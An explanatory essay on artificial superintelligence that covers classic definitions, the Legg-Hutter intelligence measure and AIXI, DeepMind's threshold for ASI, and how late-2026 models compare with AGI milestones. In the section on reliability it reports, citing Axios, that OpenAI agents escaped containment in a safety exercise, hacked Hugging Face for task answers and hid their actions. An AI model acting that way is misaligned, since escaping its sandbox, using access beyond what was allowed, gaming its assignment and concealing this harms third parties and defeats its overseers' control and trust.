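# Artificial superintelligence: what it means, when it might arrive and how its impact can be assessed

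## The idea of superintelligence and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all domains. Researchers do not generally accept any existing system as an example, so ASI remains hypothetical. Its main definitions come from the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1990s and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word into wide use.

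### From Good to Bostrom

Concern about superintelligence is older than the term. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could switch it off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019).

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good called the resulting feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity*, Chalmers's philosophical analysis of the idea, credits Good with the basic argument. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it would be the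 last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge widened the idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), listing four ways greater-than-human intelligence could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of human affairs stop working. He also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in some deeper way. Vinge found this deeper difference hard to describe except by asking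 about a dog's mind run at enormous speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence", a word Vinge had used in passing. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) applies it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, among them social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

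### The 2014 definition, phrase by phrase

Most later writers start from a looser definition in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which counts an intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" and does so in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered the wording as tentative and conceded later in the book that it was still quite vague, and each part of it involves a choice that the wording leaves unstated.

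To interpret "greatly exceeds", one must first decide whom the system has to exceed. The short definition mentions only "humans", but when Bostrom returns to it a chapter later, he compares superintelligence with the best current human minds. This standard is much higher, since a machine could outperform the average adult at everything and still be worse than specialists in every field. By "current", Bostrom means the early twenty-first century, and he remarks that by the standards of the Pleistocene, present-day humanity might already come close to superintelligence.

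The second choice is the margin by which a system must exceed human ability. For speed, Bostrom suggests several orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of at least hundreds or thousands. In other cases he leaves the margin to the reader's judgment. He also describes a further stage, "strong superintelligence", at which a system has vastly more intellectual capability than all of contemporary humanity combined. A machine that outclasses each person could still fall far short of one that outclasses civilization, yet people can use "superintelligence" for either.

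*Cognitive performance* is judged by what a system gets done, regardless of how it works inside. Bodily skill doesn't count either, so a very fast mind that could do everything a person can except dance would still qualify as superintelligent. The term refers to performance with limited time and memory. Without those limits, the differences between minds would disappear, because an ordinary person with endless paper and time could in principle carry out by hand any computation that a computer can.

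The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" excludes Deep Fritz, a program that can only play chess. "Virtually" allows some gaps, though Bostrom does not give a number. "Of interest" does not specify whose interest, but he says in a note that he cares about abilities with economic or strategic significance. A system that outdid every living scientist and engineer but could not make sense of a family quarrel would probably be excluded by the 1998 definition, which explicitly mentions social skills, and would be a borderline case under the 2014 definition.

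### Narrow systems, AGI and ASI

Much of the confusion about superintelligence comes from treating breadth and level of ability as the same thing. A narrow superhuman system outperforms people, but only in a limited range of tasks. The standard example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classes it as superhuman because it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic long before AlphaFold, but that ability alone did not make them superintelligent.

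Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can handle a broad range of tasks at roughly a human level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. For example, a firm could use a single AGI program as a bookkeeper one month, a translator the next and a paralegal after that. The program would do each job about as well as an ordinary employee, with about as much training. Writers differ on which human sets the standard and which tasks count.

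ASI has both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as significantly more capable "across the board" than human-level AGI. In the hypothetical case, the program would now keep better books than the best accountant, design better drugs than the best pharmaceutical laboratory and negotiate better treaties than the best diplomat, all by a wide margin.

Morris and colleagues proposed a grid, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), whose rows run from no AI up to "superhuman" and whose columns run from narrow to general. In the top row, AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are in the narrow column, and ASI is in the general column, marked "not yet achieved". To qualify for that row, a system must outperform 100% of humans. The grid does not require a large margin, so a system could qualify and still fall short of Bostrom's "greatly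 exceeds".

Real systems do not fit neatly into any of these categories. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, alongside voice assistants such as Siri, while some think current models have gone beyond that. The same paper gives a reason to side with the minority, because it describes models whose abilities are wide-ranging but "jagged": they do well at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge and badly at long-term memory storage and speed. The strongest systems of late 2026 are more capable still, and a definition that requires an even spread of ability is poorly suited to classifying them.

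### Three ways of being superintelligent

One mind can be better than another in several ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence roughly correspond to these three kinds of improvement.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a software copy of a scanned human brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Vinge calls the same idea "weak superhumanity".

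A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organization. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people are alive on MegaEarth at once. Unlike his 1998 definition, this one can include a loosely connected society. Existing companies still don't qualify, but for a different reason. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains that they are strong examples of collective intelligence, but that Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for something far more powerful than any current human group.

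A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom illustrates this by comparing people with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and chimpanzees can be trained intensively for years, yet none of them acquires complex language or makes long-term plans as people do. The difference seems to lie in how the human brain works. A quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence as ours surpasses that of these animals, perhaps through some mental faculty that no human has.

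The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, while numbers help when people can split a task into parts and check the parts separately. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Quality matters for problems that neither speed nor numbers can solve, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*. He adds that any one of the three forms could in time build the other two, so the distinction matters most at the start.

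MegaEarth is the least secure of these examples. A commenter on the reading-group post objected that adding scientists does little for science, and used four lists of important advances to claim that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The count is informal, and a list of "important" advances may only have room for a limited number per decade. But on either explanation, a millionfold increase in population would produce much less than a millionfold increase in discoveries. MegaEarth would meet Bostrom's definition only if the increase in discoveries were still very large, though not necessarily proportional, and that is an assumption about how research scales.

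### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require consciousness, and he takes no position on whether such a system would be conscious. He grants that the answer might matter greatly for moral questions, but sets it aside because he is studying what would cause a superintelligence to exist and what it would then do.

A superintelligence does not have to be artificial. In his online *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) allowed for "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry", and two of Vinge's four routes similarly involve enhancing people. The "artificial" in ASI therefore limits the subject to machines and excludes enhanced people.

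A third open question is what goals a superintelligence would have. Bostrom sees no reason to expect an AI to feel love, hate or pride unless someone deliberately builds in such motives, and an observer can infer little about a system's goals from its high ability. Bostrom changed his mind about including wisdom in the definition. His 1998 version listed general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. By 2014 he was describing a hypothetical, superbly coordinated organization that could run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but that destroyed itself by getting a few large questions wrong. He still counts it as a collective superintelligence, so the assumption that a superintelligence would by definition know best depends on the 1998 wording.

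### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of superintelligence are usually probability distributions, which spread a forecaster's belief over many possible dates. Surveys from 2012 and 2013 that Bostrom reports are an example, though they are now only of historical interest. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The surveys' term for this was "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which later surveys define more strictly. In the combined answers, the chance was 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

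The median is the 50% date, 2040. A forecaster with that median thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2040 as to happen later or never. The median is different from the single most likely year. In this example, 40 percentage points of probability fall between 2022 and 2040, or about 2.2 points a year, and another 40 fall between 2040 and 2075, or about 1.1 points a year. The most likely year is therefore probably before 2040. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, with a fairly early peak and a long tail of late dates, and a single year in a headline doesn't show it. Bostrom thought these surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

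Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they apply only if something else happens first. The same surveys asked how soon superintelligence would follow once human-level machines existed. The combined answers gave it a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Without the condition, readers could mistake the 75% for the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of the survey. An unconditional estimate must also account for the chance that human-level machines arrive. Multiplying a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 by a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of that gives about a 38% chance of superintelligence by 2070 along that path. Cases in which human-level machines arrive after 2040 would add something to this figure. The respondents also had to assume that science would continue without a major disruption, so the dates for human-level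 machines are conditional too.

People who accept all of these terms still disagree about what counts as superintelligence, when it might arrive and what effect it would have. The first disagreement contributes to the other two, because a forecaster who means a machine better than any single expert will tend to predict an earlier date and a smaller upheaval than one who means a machine more capable than humanity as a whole.

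## Superintelligence as a region on a scale of general intelligence

Under Bostrom's definition, a system either is superintelligent or is not. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter instead treat intelligence as a continuous quantity with no natural break at the human level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that both helped write, uses this scale to describe future AI. It places human-level AGI roughly at the level of the median person, ASI in a region well above that, and "universal AI" at a theoretical maximum that no real machine can reach. On this view, the exact boundaries matter little as long as AGI and ASI are far apart.

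### A score across all computable environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter arrived at this definition after surveying dozens of informal ones. They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, and IQ only ranks people against other people.

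To make this precise, Legg and Hutter borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this format.

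An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far. A computer program can play this role, and so can a person pressing keys.
- $\mu$ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
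- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
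- $\Sigma$ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments are added up, and $\Upsilon$ is the total.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, but a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same.

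Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a narrow system with superhuman skill at chess. But chess is only one environment with a small weight in the formula, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a crude program that only records which action has tended to lead to reward after each observation.

It is harder to say where people would score. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in very simple environments but could not predict how they would do in others, since much of the brain specializes in processing information from human senses. They wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might compare well with people. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) mentions an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small artificial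 environments. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited the algorithm. Nobody has yet found the human region on the scale, so the claim that ASI lies far above it rests on a judgment about abilities rather than a comparison of scores.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised before the measure existed. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight, as the formula does. After each observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, which reduces the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation badly. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity, because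 it explores when the information is likely to increase its later reward and stops once it knows enough.

AIXI has the best weighted average, but a worse agent can get lucky and beat it in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player says yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

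Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but *From AGI to ASI* notes that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. AIXI also cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because its list of possible environments includes only computable ones and AIXI is not computable. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have extended the theory to address this.

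### Does the formula reward the right things?

For example, suppose there are only two environments. The simple one has a two-bit program, so its weight is 1/4, and the complex one has a five-bit program, so its weight is 1/32.

| | Reward in the simple environment (weight 1/4) | Reward in the complex environment (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.178 |

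A's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228, and B's is about 0.178. A scores higher although B does nine times as well in the complex environment. A perfect result there would raise B's score only to 0.181. B would score higher than A only if the complex environment's program were at most one bit longer than the simple one's.

This is a problem for a scale of superintelligence, because the work people would most want from an ASI, such as designing drugs or running a power grid, presumably involves complex environments. Someone hiring for that work would choose B. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the formula.

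Legg and Hutter argue in defense that an agent often has too little evidence to tell what kind of world it is in, so it must rely on good prior assumptions. An intelligence measure should therefore reward agents that make such assumptions, even if the assumptions sometimes lead them to fail. The weights also cannot all be equal, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Unequal weights avoid the objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no strategy beats any other when one averages evenly over all possible problems. These last two points support unequal weights in general, but they do not show that the weight should halve with every bit.

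The toy case also exaggerates the problem, because it has only one complex environment. In the full formula, each complex environment has little weight, but there are very many of them. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more, and by thirty symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers. Some of these long programs may describe simple environments in a roundabout way, though, so program length overstates how much of the weight falls on complex ones.

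*From AGI to ASI* accepts that performance across all computable worlds may not be the best guide to usefulness in ours. The score could count only tasks of current or future human interest, but strictly limiting it to them would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. The paper uses the score as a conceptual guide and does not try to calculate it. It also notes that two agents can have similar scores but very different strengths, which is one reason to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity.

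### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine that runs its program. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine similar to Lisp, a programming language that handles lists well. On that machine, environments that are easy to describe with lists would have short programs and therefore large weights. A machine similar to Prolog, a language for logical rules, would give large weights to a different set of environments.

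Any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program, can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But a few bits can reverse a ranking. In the toy case, if the complex environment had a two-bit program on a different machine and the simple one had a five-bit program, B would win by 0.244 to 0.053.

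Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the dependence can be extreme. They constructed a reference machine that gives a very large weight to a "dogmatic" environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts with these weights will follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and so it never learns that departing wouldn't end its rewards. Its score on an ordinary reference machine can then be close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, which he and Leike now called "entirely subjective".

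One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Müller tried to identify one from how compactly machines can simulate each other, but proved that the calculation has no solution. Requiring short translations to and from a trusted machine does not help either, because one must still choose that machine.

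Legg and Veness accept that bad reference machines exist, but argue that a simple, fairly natural one will give sensible results. They add that very powerful agents would score highly on any machine if they could first practice on sample environments, which Leike and Hutter's agents cannot do. To test the idea, they built a practical version of the measure, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which runs agents in randomly generated BF environments and averages their rewards. In trials of 100,000 steps, six agents finished in the expected order, from one that acted at random up to an approximation of AIXI. Small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference, but in shorter trials the AIXI approximation ranked lower because it learned slowly. The results are encouraging but limited, since all the agents were simple and all the machines were variants of one design.

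AIQ also partly answers the complaint that the Legg-Hutter score is incomputable. A program made of random bits is more likely to be short than long, so sampling programs favors simplicity without requiring a calculation of Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter had already argued that a good definition does not have to be a practical test, and compared intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, which no finite set of checks can confirm. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The same problem applies to intelligence tests that use a fixed set of human tasks.

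### DeepMind's threshold for ASI

Since nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, *From AGI to ASI* defines its terms by comparison with people. An AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Today's models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI would be too. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all domains. The comparison is with groups because a single ASI might run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is one individual or many.

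The report bases its concrete minimum for ASI on tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, and would perhaps work at least ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that would mean surpassing 200,000 years of expert work in about one year. This is a higher bar than Bostrom's comparison with the best individual minds, but much lower than his "strong superintelligence", which surpasses all of humanity combined. The report places a system that only matched individual experts across a broad set of tasks between AGI and ASI, although it describes such a system as arguably a form of superintelligence.

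The comparison needs a date because people become more capable as their tools, textbooks and education improve. A system that outperforms experts with 2010 technology might not outperform the same experts with 2040 technology. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building their own ASI and giving it the task, and then nothing could ever count as superhuman. The report assumes that the experts could not build an ASI in ten years with 2010 technology.

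A fixed date makes the definition stable but hard to apply, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010. A test would also take years. *From AGI to ASI* therefore warns that people might not recognize an ASI, especially if they only gave it mundane tasks. A spectacular result in a single field, such as mathematics, would not be enough to identify one either. The recent AI achievements that the report lists include a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

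The report also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which would not need a date. It counts a system as an ASI if the system performs about equally well with or without the help of a large group of people. The report rejected this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet. If people can use AI to increase their own abilities, they might keep adding something useful long after the AI had surpassed any unaided group. The report also found the name misleading, because even people who had no more thinking to contribute would still have to direct the system toward results that humans find useful and worthwhile.

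### Why AI might not stop at the human level

*From AGI to ASI* argues that AI trained to match people is unlikely to level off at that point, mainly because AIs are programs, which can do things that brains cannot.

Copying is the clearest example. It takes years to train a human specialist, and nobody can duplicate one. An AI's operators can copy both its code and its memory, so each new copy starts with everything the original has learned, and they can pause or delete copies when demand falls. AI can also work faster on better hardware, or explore more possibilities in parallel. Today's language models can already take in several books in seconds and memorize large parts of the internet. Identical AI systems can also share experience directly by combining the adjustments that each makes to its internal settings as it learns, whereas people have to put what they know into words, which loses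 much of the detail. All of these advantages grow with more computing power, which helps people much less.

The report argues that these advantages could lead to ASI even if no single AI became much smarter than a person, because millions of human-level systems, each thinking orders of magnitude faster than a person, could together surpass any human organization. This scenario resembles Bostrom's MegaEarth and has a similar weakness. Human groups benefit from diversity as well as numbers, and *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much a group of near-identical systems would gain from working together. As with any collective superintelligence, the argument is strongest for tasks that a group can divide up.

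Digital systems may also have disadvantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. The report also discusses N. Lawrence's argument that people developed deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate slowly and must compress what they know. A machine that can exchange large amounts of raw data has less need for such abstractions and may never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI at least some human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Other obstacles, such as shortages of data or money, affect how soon ASI could arrive and whether progress might stall.

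### What no superintelligence could do

An ASI would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, however intelligent it became. Physics limits how fast information can travel, how much of it fits in a finite space and how little energy computation can use. A signal at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to get halfway around the Earth. In that time, a processor performing a billion steps a second completes 67 million steps. An ASI spread across several continents would therefore have to do much of its thinking locally.

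Experiments take time as well. If researchers need to know how a treatment affects patients after five years, even an ASI must wait five years unless it can simulate the patients accurately enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to produce. Measurements have finite precision, which limits how well anyone can predict or control a complicated system such as the weather. The theory behind AIXI also implies a limit on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over all computable environments.

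Other limits come from logic and mathematics. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Some problems are solvable in principle but would take far too much computation. Playing provably perfect chess, for example, would require searching too many positions, and *From AGI to ASI* concludes that even an ASI could not do it.

We can infer little from these limits about what an ASI could achieve in practice. Chess programs play superbly without searching every position, and good approximations may exist for many other problems that are impossible to solve perfectly. We therefore do not claim to know whether an ASI could cure aging, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation is possible may be to look for one and run it.

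## Definitions by test, milestone and statute

Some researchers think a definition is only useful if people can tell when a system has met it. DeepMind's threshold for ASI would fail that test, because nobody could compare a system with tens of thousands of experts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria shift each time AI masters a task that seemed to need human intellect. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term because people use it so differently, and tracks a series of narrower milestones instead.

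Legg and Hutter think a good definition can be impossible to test. Legislators have less freedom to use an untestable definition, because people need to know whether they are breaking the law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Anyone applying a legal definition would first have to decide whether it already covers the best AI on the market.

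### The strongest public model of December 2026

That model is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave it 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the previous record of 169. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable there, but the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

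Much of the public evidence of what such systems can do comes from Fable's recent predecessors and rivals. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. With older methods, verifying a single operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

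All of this work is in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, so it is weaker evidence about tasks such as running a negotiation or judging which of two job candidates will turn out better. The gaps are harder to document than the successes. In December 2025, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters thought it especially plausible that AI is poor at learning continually on the job and that it needs far more examples than a person does. Newer models may have narrowed both gaps.

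Reliability is another weakness. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. All this took considerable skill, but an employer who wanted the assignment done honestly could not have relied on them.

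### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes a grid that defines its upper levels by the share of people a system outperforms. At Level 1, "emerging", a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system at Level 2 reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" at Level 3 the 90th, and a "virtuoso" at Level 4 the 99th. At Level 5, "superhuman", it outperforms everyone. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare an AI translator only with people who know both languages.

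To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 because the chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at a competent level but did worse at most other tasks.

Fable 5.2 has almost certainly left Level 1. It probably qualifies as competent, since doing at least as well as half of skilled adults is a modest standard for a system of its ability, and it would rank far higher in programming and mathematics. Whether it is an expert in general depends on which tasks go on the list and how many count as "most", both of which Morris and colleagues left open. They argued that nobody could list every task a general intelligence might perform, and that a benchmark would have to keep adding new ones.

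It does not meet Level 5, the only level that the grid equates with ASI. A system falls short of that level on a task if even one person does better, and AI companies still rely on people to direct important parts of their work.

### Ten domains of human cognition

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper adapts it into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

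The questions are often easy. One asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, while a harder one is about the shape of a molecule. Other tasks involve remembering the gist of a film, keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly. The paper gives these scores:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
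| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but did not improve in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points it still lacked. A model that could not store new memories but got full marks in every other domain would fail with a score of 90%.

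The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't settle Fable 5.2's result. Anyone can work it out by hand, because the framework describes kinds of tasks and lets testers write their own questions. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two testers could reach different totals. For example, they might disagree about a model that saves notes to a file and rereads them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities and avoid tasks that a system can solve with "compensatory strategies". A strict tester would therefore give the model no credit for using the file, although an employer might not care how it remembers.

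It is also unclear whether a theory of human intelligence fits machines. The ten domains reflect how abilities vary among people. A person who can prove theorems can also remember yesterday's conversation, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a few tests. The scores above suggest that AI does not follow the same pattern. The paper also weights the domains equally to reward breadth, so auditory processing, including rhythm, counts as much as reasoning.

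The scale cannot identify a superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that can settle a decades-old conjecture gets the same 10%. The paper states that the scale measures human-level ability and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. A system that outperforms every living scientist could score lower (90%) than one that is no better than a single well-educated adult (100%).

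### Milestones in automating work

The AI Futures Project defines the milestones for its forecasting model mainly by the work an AI could take over. The first is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". It must qualify as an Automated Coder and have excellent research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match the taste that a present-day AI project would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. In practice, a company has reached this point if it would rather rely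 on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Fable 5.2 probably isn't an Automated Coder, and if it isn't, it cannot be a SAR. In mid-2026, one of the forecasters estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the leading model at 161 on the Epoch index, with growth of 15 points a year. At that pace, Fable's 174 is about ten months further on. The forecaster also assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Ten months would therefore raise it from 1 to 4, making programmers about five times as fast. This calculation is rough and its starting estimate is a guess, but the result is far below 20.

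Research taste may be less of an obstacle. The update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. But matching experts is a lower standard than matching a team made up entirely of top researchers, and much of a researcher's judgment concerns questions that nobody can check quickly.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is "at least as good as top human experts" at almost every cognitive task, and the 2026 update defines AGI this way. The AI Futures Project turns this into a thought experiment in which the AI gets a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, and must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them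 using half of the country's AI computing power.

The test is easier to picture than the definition, but it may also be easier to meet, because an AI could replace most remote workers by doing their jobs as well as they do, without matching the top expert in each field. Fable 5.2 probably fails the test. It cannot yet replace programmers, and programming is among the things AI does best, so it is unlikely to replace 95% of remote workers. Low adoption alone wouldn't prove that it fails, because the test concerns what the AI could do after three months of preparation, and many employers have not tried to replace workers with it.

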